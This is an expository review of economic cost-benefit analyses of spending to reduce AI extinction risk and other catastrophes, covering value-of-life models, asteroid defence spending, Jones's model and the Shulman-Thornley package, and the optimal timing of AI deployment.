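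Even when each catastrophe has a finite price, the prices can't simply be added together. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, explain why with an example of two disasters, each certain to halve consumption on the same future date unless society prevents it. Preventing either one means giving up a share of consumption both today and on that date.

If only one disaster threatened, people would give up to 33% of their consumption to prevent it. If a second also threatened, they would give up 40% to prevent the first, because they would be poorer in future and would value the saved consumption more. They would give up only 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% they would give up if the amount for one simply doubled.

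Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since its benefit of 40% exceeds its cost of 35%. But once society has committed to the first project, the second is worth only 33% of the consumption that remains, and it still costs 35%. Martin and Pindyck calculate total welfare as −5 if society prevents neither disaster, −4.73 if it prevents both and −4.62 if it prevents just one, so preventing just one is best.

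Choosing the best single project first and then considering the rest can also lead to the wrong policy. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, but the best policy is to prevent only the second and third.

Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven hazards, using figures they stress are speculative. Each hazard is worth preventing when considered alone. The amounts people would pay to prevent each one add up to 46% of consumption, but they would pay only 34% to prevent all seven. Which ones to prevent depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a moderate rate, society should prevent viral pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At a faster rate, severe losses count for more, and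 society should also prevent a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms.

The ordinary rule still works for projects that are few and very small compared with the economy. A safeguard costing $5 billion is less than 0.02% of America's yearly output, so an agency can assess it separately. A plan to spend a tenth of national income on AI risk would have to compete with plans of similar size for pandemics and other threats. In their 2020 paper, Martin and Pindyck estimate that eliminating major pandemics alone would be worth more than 10% of consumption every year.

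### What spending on asteroids implies

Actual spending on another extinction risk gives a rough check on prices based on the VSL. Charles Jones uses a model based on the VSL to argue that society should devote a substantial share of its income to reducing AI risk. Chevalier (2025) responds in *Existential AI risk* with the example of asteroids. Like AI, an asteroid could kill everyone or do more local damage, and no country can keep the benefits of preventing an impact to itself.

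NASA, the American space agency, set up a planetary defence office in the mid-2010s. In 2022 its DART spacecraft struck a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier generously puts the cost of the whole effort at $3 billion and guesses that it has halved the danger. She estimates the original yearly risk to the United States by adding the chance of an asteroid that could end civilisation, about 1 in 700,000, to the chance of a smaller "city-killer" multiplied by the 2% of the earth's surface that the country covers:

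1/700,000 + 2% × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million

Halving this removes 1.2 in a million each year, or 12 in a million over the ten years that she considers. The rest of the calculation divides the cost by the expected number of American deaths prevented:

12/1,000,000 × 340,000,000 ≈ 4,080 deaths

$3 billion ÷ 4,080 ≈ $0.74 million per death

Chevalier rounds this to $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses as a benchmark. At Jones's value, the same reduction in risk would have justified spending about $31 billion.

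The result depends on some doubtful inputs. The calculation assumes that a city-killer that hits the United States would kill the entire population. The halving matters most, and Chevalier calls it a back-of-the-envelope guess. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Assumption | Implied value per death prevented |
|---|---|
| Chevalier's inputs | $0.74 million |
| Only the larger asteroids count | $1.2 million |
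| The programme removed 5% of the risk, not 50% | $7.4 million |

If the programme removed only a twentieth of the risk, spending would match Jones's benchmark. Chevalier lists other reasons the implied value could be higher, including the continuing cost of monitoring and the possibility that DART worked better than its planners expected. She still thinks spending is probably low by the standards of the VSL.

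One possible explanation is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Another is that they care a lot but have trouble understanding very small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians to spend more. A 2023 survey fits the second explanation better, since 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority among NASA's tasks and only 9% thought the agency should not do it. But the respondents didn't have to give anything up or divide a budget. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI because the probability of disaster is itself a matter of opinion, so the public can't easily judge whether spending is adequate.

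Chevalier also suggests that countries free-ride, leaving others to pay for protection that everyone enjoys. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, which is roughly in line with its lower VSL, and other countries spend almost nothing. Free-riding can explain why the world spends so little, but it explains the American figure less well, because the $0.74 million excludes foreign lives and the United States pays for most of the world's asteroid defence.

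Chevalier warns that if the United States accepts costly limits on AI development, countries that stand to gain more from quick growth may respond by taking greater risks. This would do more harm than failing to contribute, because the absolute reduction in global risk would be smaller than the reduction achieved in American laboratories.

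## What do the published cost-benefit cases for AI safety spending assume?

The best-known cost-benefit cases for AI safety spending assume that the money would reduce risk by a certain amount, and their conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. Jones (2025) concludes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP every year. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a $400 billion package against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war would pass a standard government cost-benefit test. Both cases use the dollar values that regulators ordinarily assign to lives, and neither relies on the interests of future generations.

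### Jones's condition for the best level of spending

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that Covid deaths and the cost of preventing them were easy to identify, while the threat from AI and the spending that would reduce it are much less clear.

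The main argument comes from a model. A typical person divides their income between consumption, *c*, and safety spending, *x*. At the end of a period of several years, there is a single risk of extinction, δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. A person who survives enjoys the rest of their life, which has a discounted utility of *W*. At the best level of spending, one more dollar for safety adds as much expected future utility as it takes from the present:

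*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × *W*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* gives a product of three terms:

*x*/*c* = [−δ′(*x*) × *x*/δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [*W*/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*)]

The first term is the effectiveness of spending, η: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third, *V*, is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of their yearly consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *x*/*c* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), so the condition becomes:

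*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Jones first tries round numbers. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the result is:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The effectiveness figure is a relative reduction in risk. Spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its value, from 1% to 0.9999%, an absolute reduction of 0.0001 percentage points. Doubling spending would remove about 0.7% of the risk. At a baseline of 0.1%, the formula would give 0.18%.

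Jones calls an effectiveness of at least 0.01 plausible but gives no evidence for it, and Lashkari questions this step in slides. The rough formula also always recommends some spending, because keeping η the same at every budget implies that the first few dollars are extraordinarily effective.

### What Jones's spending shares would buy

The full model lets effectiveness change with the budget. Let δ₀ be the baseline risk, φ the share of it that any amount of money could remove, and ξ the share of that removable part that one year's entire GDP would remove. If total spending comes to *n* years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

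δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × (1 − ξ)^*n*

Jones's main case sets the initial risk, δ₀, at 1%. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk (φ = 50%), and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half (ξ = 50%). In slides from August 2025, Jones describes this as lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is an absolute cut of 0.25 percentage points and a relative cut of 25%.

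The table shows the spending shares Jones reports for a ten-year period and the cuts in risk calculated from Jones's figures. Each row after the first changes one input.

| Case | Best yearly spending | Absolute cut | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% of GDP | 0.33 points | 33% |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.11 points | 22% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0.80 points | 40% |
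| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.07 points | 7% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.07 points | 7% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.22 points | 22% |

The main case recommends almost nine times as much as the rough formula, chiefly because its effectiveness is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

Jones also derives a rule for when to spend nothing. Let *T* be the length of the period in years, and let WTP be the most people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Zero spending is best if, approximately:

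ξ × *T* × WTP < 1

To find willingness to pay, Jones lowers the value of life to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the risk arrives. After discounting, this is about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP. The left side of the rule is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones recommends spending. If either φ or ξ were five times smaller, or if the baseline risk were 0.1%, the left side would fall below 1 and the best budget would be zero.

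Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations. The baseline risk varied between 0% and 2%, φ between 0% and 100%, ξ between 0% and 99%, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and the period between 5 and 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the baseline risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the proportion of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

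The 65.1% is the share of Jones's chosen combinations that support the spending, not the probability that the spending is worthwhile. A narrower range for the baseline or for ξ would change this share. A government must also set a single budget before it knows which combination is true, and the best single budget isn't necessarily the average of the best budgets for each combination.

Jones's wording has become more cautious. In the January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP "is optimal" in most scenarios, but changed this to "can be justified" in the March version. In January 2026, Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that it was impossible to give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson's article repeats the earlier simulation results and the 1% minimum, which comes to more than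 $310 billion a year, but gives no new evidence on effectiveness.

### Why the recommended shares are too high

The spending shares are too high for the model's own inputs. In the main case, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. For 340 million Americans, that means 850,000 fewer expected deaths, worth $8.5 trillion at $10 million each. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, so smaller budgets do better per dollar, but even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The best budget on these inputs is therefore zero, yet the model's optimum is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. That is more than twice the 0.6 years of GDP that Jones says people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk.

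The cause is a mismatch of units. Spending in the model is a share of ten years' income, but the value of life is measured in single years of income. With a ten-year period, this makes the value of life ten times too high. Jones converts the units correctly in the paper's opening argument, where removing a 1% risk is worth somewhat more than one year's GDP per person, which justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year for twenty years. In the model's main case, spending would total more than that but remove only a third of the same risk.

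If both are measured in years, *T* drops out of the rule for zero spending, and the left side falls from 3 to 0.3. The best budget then becomes zero in eleven of the twelve cases for which Jones publishes results. In the remaining case, which also counts the welfare of one future generation as large as the present population, the best budget is about 5% of GDP a year, compared with the published 29.5%. Across the ranges in Jones's simulations, roughly 15% of combinations would justify some spending, instead of 67%.

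Safety spending can still be worthwhile after the correction, but the case for it depends on a higher baseline risk or a more effective way to spend. With the other inputs as in the main case, spending becomes worthwhile once the baseline exceeds about 2.4%. The corrected model supports no spending at a baseline of 1%, but at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it supports spending about 8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 3.9%.

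That makes the quality of the survey important. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect its answers, including sensitivity to how questions are framed, and quotes critics who think the survey reflects the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Jones avoids much of this criticism by choosing 1%, but anyone whose case needs 5% would have to answer it.

Effectiveness matters just as much. In slides from 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. At $10 million per life, the spending would have to prevent 10,000 expected American deaths to break even, which requires lowering the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. Against a baseline of 1%, that is a relative cut of 0.3%. The main case implies that the first $100 billion would achieve a relative cut of about 0.1%. Whether the $100 billion is worth spending therefore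 depends on a small difference in effectiveness that nobody has measured. Summaries of the argument can omit the size of the cut. In *I think we will be ok*, for example, the economist Joshua Gans describes Jones as showing that people should pay $100 billion to reduce the risk "significantly".

Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. If the most effective safeguard is to develop AI more slowly, its main drawback is that the benefits of AI arrive later, which a safety budget doesn't measure.

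### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the baseline, they take three estimates by Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

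This comes to 1.85% per decade if spread evenly over the century. Shulman and Thornley accept that most of the danger from AI and pandemics may come in later decades, though they think better preparation by then could partly offset this.

Ord's estimates for AI and pandemics refer to existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. An engineered pandemic could kill 5 billion people without destroying that potential, so Shulman and Thornley consider the pandemic figure too low for their purpose. The AI figure could be too high, because a permanent loss of control over AI might count as existential even if most people survived.

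They project that their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of under 9 billion, a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. The rest of the calculation applies this to 330 million Americans:

0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points less risk per person

0.055% × 330,000,000 = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

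$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Several inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the package. The $7 million is the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation gave for 2021, and 7% is the highest standard discount rate. The calculation also assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the risk falls only at the end of the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if the calculation counted only them.

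The result is less secure when a year of healthy life is valued at the prices used in medicine. At $100,000 per year, the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers have often used, the benefit would be $206 billion, less than the package would cost. Shulman and Thornley reject the $50,000 figure as outdated and lacking a principled basis.

### How large a relative cut does the package need?

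A cut of 0.1 percentage points from a baseline risk of 1.85% is a relative reduction of about 5%. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, or about 27% in relative terms. They put the benefit of this larger cut at more than five times the cost, and at more than 20 times if they also use a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

They argue that a 0.1-percentage-point reduction is plausible by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. But one in 1,000 is the same as 0.1%, so the thought experiment adds no evidence. It may also make the claim sound more modest than "the package would prevent one in every 18 catastrophes", which describes the same reduction.

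If the baseline risk is lower, the same absolute reduction requires a larger relative reduction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of losing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.85%. Lowering that by 0.1 percentage points would be a relative reduction of 12%, and lowering it by 0.5 points would be one of 59%. Their baseline for an event that kills 5 billion people would be lower, so the required relative reductions would be larger.

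The package also combines measures against three very different hazards, which are pandemics, AI and nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Almost all of the money would go to pandemic measures, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a national system that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI safety research and governance and measures against nuclear war would each receive up to $10 billion. The table divides the decade's risk among the three hazards and uses the unfavourable inputs that give $646 billion to show how much risk each part of the package would have to remove to cover its own cost.

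| Part of the package | Cost | Risk over the decade | Cut needed to cover the cost | As a share of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 0.30% | 0.046 points | 15% |
| Nuclear war | up to $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.0015 points | 0.3% |
| AI | up to $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.0015 points | 0.15% |

AI accounts for more than half of the risk but only about 3% of the package's cost. The $10 billion for AI would be worth spending even if it removed only about 0.15% of the AI risk that Ord estimates. If the true AI risk over the decade were 0.01%, the spending would have to remove 15% of it to be worthwhile.

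The split also helps in judging the two headline figures, 0.1 and 0.5 points. If the spending on AI and nuclear war achieved nothing, the pandemic measures would have to remove a third of the pandemic risk to deliver 0.1 points, which is ambitious but believable for a programme of this size. The 0.5-point figure is much harder to accept because it exceeds the entire pandemic risk. Even if the package halved that risk, the combined risk from AI and nuclear war would have to fall by more than a fifth, for $20 billion. The 0.5-point figure is easier to defend if the pandemic risk is well above Ord's figure, as Shulman and Thornley believe.

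The pandemic measures have a separate justification that rests on firmer evidence. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics of that severity have struck about once a century, which gives a baseline risk of about 1% a year, so a reduction of 0.2 percentage points requires cutting the risk by 20%. Shulman and Thornley think the package could easily achieve this. Its effectiveness is still a judgment, but the baseline comes from the historical record. The AI measures have no such record, so the strength of the pandemic case is not a reason to accept the AI case.

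### Average value and marginal value

A package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if part of it fails. Suppose the first $200 billion of the package removes 0.08 percentage points of risk and the second $200 billion removes 0.02. The total reduction of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, but the first half is worth about $517 billion and the second only about $129 billion, so the government should buy only the first half. Since the package's benefit is only 1.6 times its cost, moderate differences between the parts would make some of them not worth buying.

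The best reply is that the main calculation uses unfavourable inputs throughout. With a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, removing 0.02 points would be worth about $320 billion, and the second half would pass too. This reply addresses the choice of life value and discount rate, but it doesn't help if the guess of 0.1 points is too high, and government analysts are usually reluctant to base a large programme on a guess. An unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high, but there is no record of past predictions to show whether these guesses are unbiased.

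The argument is weaker for smaller countries, because each government counts mainly the benefits to its own citizens. For the United Kingdom, the same cut in risk would prevent about 38,000 expected deaths. At roughly £2 million per death prevented, this benefit would be worth £76 billion before discounting, about a quarter of the package's cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost. On their main inputs, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

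### What the lower forecasts imply

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' much lower risk estimates from the 2022 tournament. It is a personal forum post whose author had not checked the calculations, but its main figures follow from its inputs. It estimates what a 1% relative cut in risk would be worth to the United States, at $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate. In the tournament, extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table converts each relative cut in risk by 2050 into percentage points.

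| Hazard | Baseline risk by 2050 | Absolute cut | Worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All catastrophes | 3.85% | 0.0385 points | $44 billion |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 1.83% | 0.0183 points | $21 billion |
| AI catastrophe | 0.73% | 0.0073 points | $8.4 billion |
| Extinction from any cause | 0.3% | 0.003 points | $35 billion |
| Extinction from AI | 0.03% | 0.0003 points | $3.4 billion |

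The post fixes the relative cut in risk at 1%, so its results depend on the baseline risk, the death toll and the discount rate. The tournament's domain experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% instead of 0.73%, which would raise the value of the same relative cut from $8.4 billion to about $58 billion. Reducing extinction risk is worth a lot despite the low probability of extinction because the post assumes that any other catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of the population, the minimum to count as a catastrophe. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is therefore worth ten times as much as cutting the risk of other catastrophes by the same amount.

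Discounting can outweigh a rising baseline risk. The superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe rises from 0.73% by 2050 to 2.13% by 2100. Yet the value of a 1% relative cut falls from $8.4 billion to $5.9 billion, because the post counts every death at the end of the period, so the 2100 deaths are discounted for 50 more years.

Divided evenly over 28 years, the $8.4 billion comes to about $300 million a year. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. At $50 million a year, the spending would pay for itself, from the American point of view, if it removed about 0.17% of the risk. The United States spent $5.2 billion on reducing nuclear threats in 2008, about $7.2 billion in 2023 prices. A 1% cut in nuclear risk is worth about $750 million a year, so nuclear spending at the 2008 level would have to remove nearly 10% of the risk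 to pay for itself.

The post says that nobody knows how much risk current spending removes. The post considers it "pretty likely" that some measures could achieve a 1% cut for less than the amounts in the table, but doesn't name any or estimate their cost.

### What a percentage point of risk is supposed to cost

The assumptions about effectiveness are easiest to compare as the cost of removing one percentage point of risk. The lowest figure in the table below comes from a reader's comment on the tournament post. The reader recalled an opinion that $100 million could remove 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. That opinion was a reply to *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, a 2021 question on an effective altruism forum. Other replies varied widely.

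| Source | Assumed effect | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Forum reply | 0.01 points for $100 million | $10 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred estimate | 0.5 points for $400 billion | $800 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | 0.1 points for $400 billion | $4 trillion |
| Jones, main case | 0.25 points for a year's GDP | $124 trillion |

The highest figure is about 12,000 times the lowest. The sources define the harm differently, but that explains little of the gap. Diminishing returns could explain more, since the first $100 million should buy more safety per dollar than the last trillion, but even the first dollars in Jones's model remove risk at about $90 trillion per percentage point. If each life is valued at $10 million, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans. Safety spending would therefore be one of the best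 purchases a government could make if the forum figure is right, but would cost more than it is worth if Jones's is.

No direct evidence shows which figure is closest. Gan's model of safety compute doesn't help, because it assumes a value for the productivity of safety research. Expert forecasts are more relevant, but the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study covers two specific measures and doesn't include their cost, so it can't be converted into the effect of a general safety budget.

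Defences against physical hazards can be tested better, as in NASA's DART mission, and Chevalier considers asteroid defence much better defined than any current means of reducing AI risk. Private funders of AI safety may have made their own estimates, but the commenter on the tournament post had never seen a calculation that justified an actual grant. In the August 2025 slides, Jones lists as an open question which strategies would be effective, and suggests slowing down to invest in safety research or concentrating on narrow uses of AI such as medical research.

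## How are the costs and side effects of an AI safeguard counted?

A safeguard usually causes losses beyond its purchase price. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also blocks some vaccine researchers' questions, and a longer period of testing delays any benefits the system would bring. To decide whether the safeguard is worth having, analysts have to subtract these losses from the safeguard's benefit, which requires measuring both in the same unit.

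### Setting one risk against another

Relative changes in two different risks can't be subtracted from each other. Suppose a safeguard cuts one risk by 30% and raises another by 5%, and the two harms are equally bad. The net reduction depends on both baselines, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

net reduction = 30% × *r*₁ − 5% × *r*₂

| Baseline of the risk that falls | Baseline of the risk that rises | Fall | Rise | Net effect |
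|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.30 points | 0.05 points | 0.25 points safer |
| 1% | 6% | 0.30 points | 0.30 points | none |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.03 points | 0.50 points | 0.47 points more dangerous |

The safeguard does more harm than good whenever the second baseline is more than six times the first. But if the first harm were 100 times as bad as the second, the safeguard would be worthwhile even in the last row.

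Other costs aren't risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a rule under which an AI company puts all its computing power into safety research before it resumes development. The rule leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan doesn't convert these figures to a common unit, so readers who want to judge whether the rule is worthwhile have to decide how much lost value they would accept for a given reduction in risk.

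### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) derives such an exchange rate. The figures here come from the working paper. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024.

In the simpler of its two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Let *u*(*c*) be the utility of consuming *c*. Another year of use adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to utility and puts δ × *u*(*c*) at risk. People should stop when the two are equal:

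*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, dividing $250,000 for a year of life by $40,000 of yearly consumption. If AI brings growth of 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10. Society should then keep using AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

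How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. Society should then use AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, utility has an upper limit, and society should use AI for only 4.5 years, for a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5, so society shouldn't use AI at all. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration.

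The second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch and asks how large that risk could be before society should refuse. When γ is 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/*c*, with today's consumption set to 1. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half for mortality and half for impatience. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and the future is worth:

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

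With AI, consumption grows by 10%:

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The largest acceptable risk makes the gamble exactly as good as doing without AI:

1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

If AI also halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the discount rate falls to 1.5%. The future with AI is then worth 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption at once |
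|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For people with γ of 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does, because the ceiling on utility from wealth doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones describes those extra years as being "in the same units" as existential risk.

Most safeguards would delay AI instead of preventing it, and the same equations apply to a delay. With γ at 2 and a 1% risk at launch, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by at least 0.18 percentage points, or by at least 0.64 points if AI would also halve mortality. With the same mortality benefit and a 10% risk at launch, the delay must lower the risk by at least 0.46 points. The absolute reduction needed is similar at both levels of risk, but the relative reduction needed falls from 64% to less than 5%.

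Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to test a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of using AI from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring growth of 30% a year. The pause reduces welfare in most cases. It helps only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. Houlden cautions against taking the numbers literally.

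### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison for an AI that takes over decision-making and then either speeds up growth to between 5% and 40% a year or kills everyone immediately. When γ is 1, the acceptable risk ranges from 5.5% to 91%, depending on the growth rate and the discount rate. When γ is 2, it falls to between 1 and 13 in a million, thousands of times lower than in Jones's model.

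The difference comes mainly from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times yearly consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the first figure comes to almost $2 billion for each year of life. Wage studies don't support a value anywhere near this high, so the one-in-a-million figures are a poor guide to policy. The results for γ = 1 are more credible on this point because they imply that a year of life is worth about 11 times yearly consumption.

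### Counting delay in lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the cost of delay in years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cure disease and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone, *x*, satisfies:

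(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research lowers the risk while people wait. The average person has about a 1-in-40 chance of dying during each year of waiting, so research has to cut the risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points that year for the wait to be worthwhile. The table shows the best delay if research halves the risk every year.

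| Risk if launched now | Removed in the first year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | none |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 6.8 months |
| 20% | 10 points | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 25 points | 3.9 years |

The relative reduction is the same in every row, so the advice differs only because the baseline risk differs. In the last three rows, the launch happens once the risk has fallen to about 3.4%. If research removes only a tenth of the risk each year, a starting risk of 20% justifies waiting eight months, and the launch happens at a risk of almost 19%.

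In more detailed versions of the model, Bostrom often finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could study the actual system during the pause. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explicitly counts only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that stating this restriction doesn't excuse publishing policy conclusions that depend on it. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. A critic commenting on the forum version of Bostrom's paper pointed out that governments do plan for people not yet born, for example when they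 store nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they spend much less on this than on the current population.

The 97% limit also depends on valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, though his later models make only a mild adjustment for this. He accepts that anti-ageing treatments from another source could justify waiting for decades. Both calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, as Jones acknowledges. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should therefore accept less risk than either model allows.

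### Can a costly rule cause deaths?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question*, a commentary on draft requirements for federal agencies' own use of AI, argues that any rule that costs money also causes deaths, because people with lower incomes spend less on healthier lifestyles, home security and other things that protect them. The institute, a think tank critical of regulation, estimates that every $75 million of lost income causes about one death. By this estimate, a rule that costs more than $75 million for each life it saves causes more deaths than it prevents.

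Its example is a rule that costs $1 billion and saves 50 lives:

$1 billion ÷ $75 million ≈ 13 deaths

The rule still saves a net 37 lives. The institute then assumes that $750 million of the cost displaces investments that would have earned 7% a year, while the income loss that causes one death grows by 2% a year. It concludes that after about ten years the growing loss causes enough deaths to cancel the 50 lives saved, but at those rates this would take about 32 years. Letting the cost grow while the number of lives stays fixed is equivalent to discounting the lives by about 5% a year, so an analyst who already discounts benefits should not discount them again this way.

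There are two main ways to estimate the income loss that causes a death. One is to compare death rates among richer and poorer people, but a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of income because illness also makes people poor. The other starts from the VSL. If people spend 19 cents of each extra dollar on reducing their own risk of death, a loss of $75 million cuts that spending by about $14.2 million, the VSL used for American transport. The 19-cent share is hard to measure because food, housing and cars also serve other purposes. The effect also depends on who loses the money. Taking $1 billion from the shareholders of an AI company probably causes fewer deaths than taking it from poor households.

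Even if the $75 million figure is right, it should rarely change a decision that already uses the VSL, because a rule that costs more than $75 million per life saved already exceeds the VSL of $14.2 million. Adding the induced deaths separately would count the same loss twice, because the value of lost income already includes the safety that people would have bought with it. The argument about induced deaths has more force where a law requires an agency to ignore costs.

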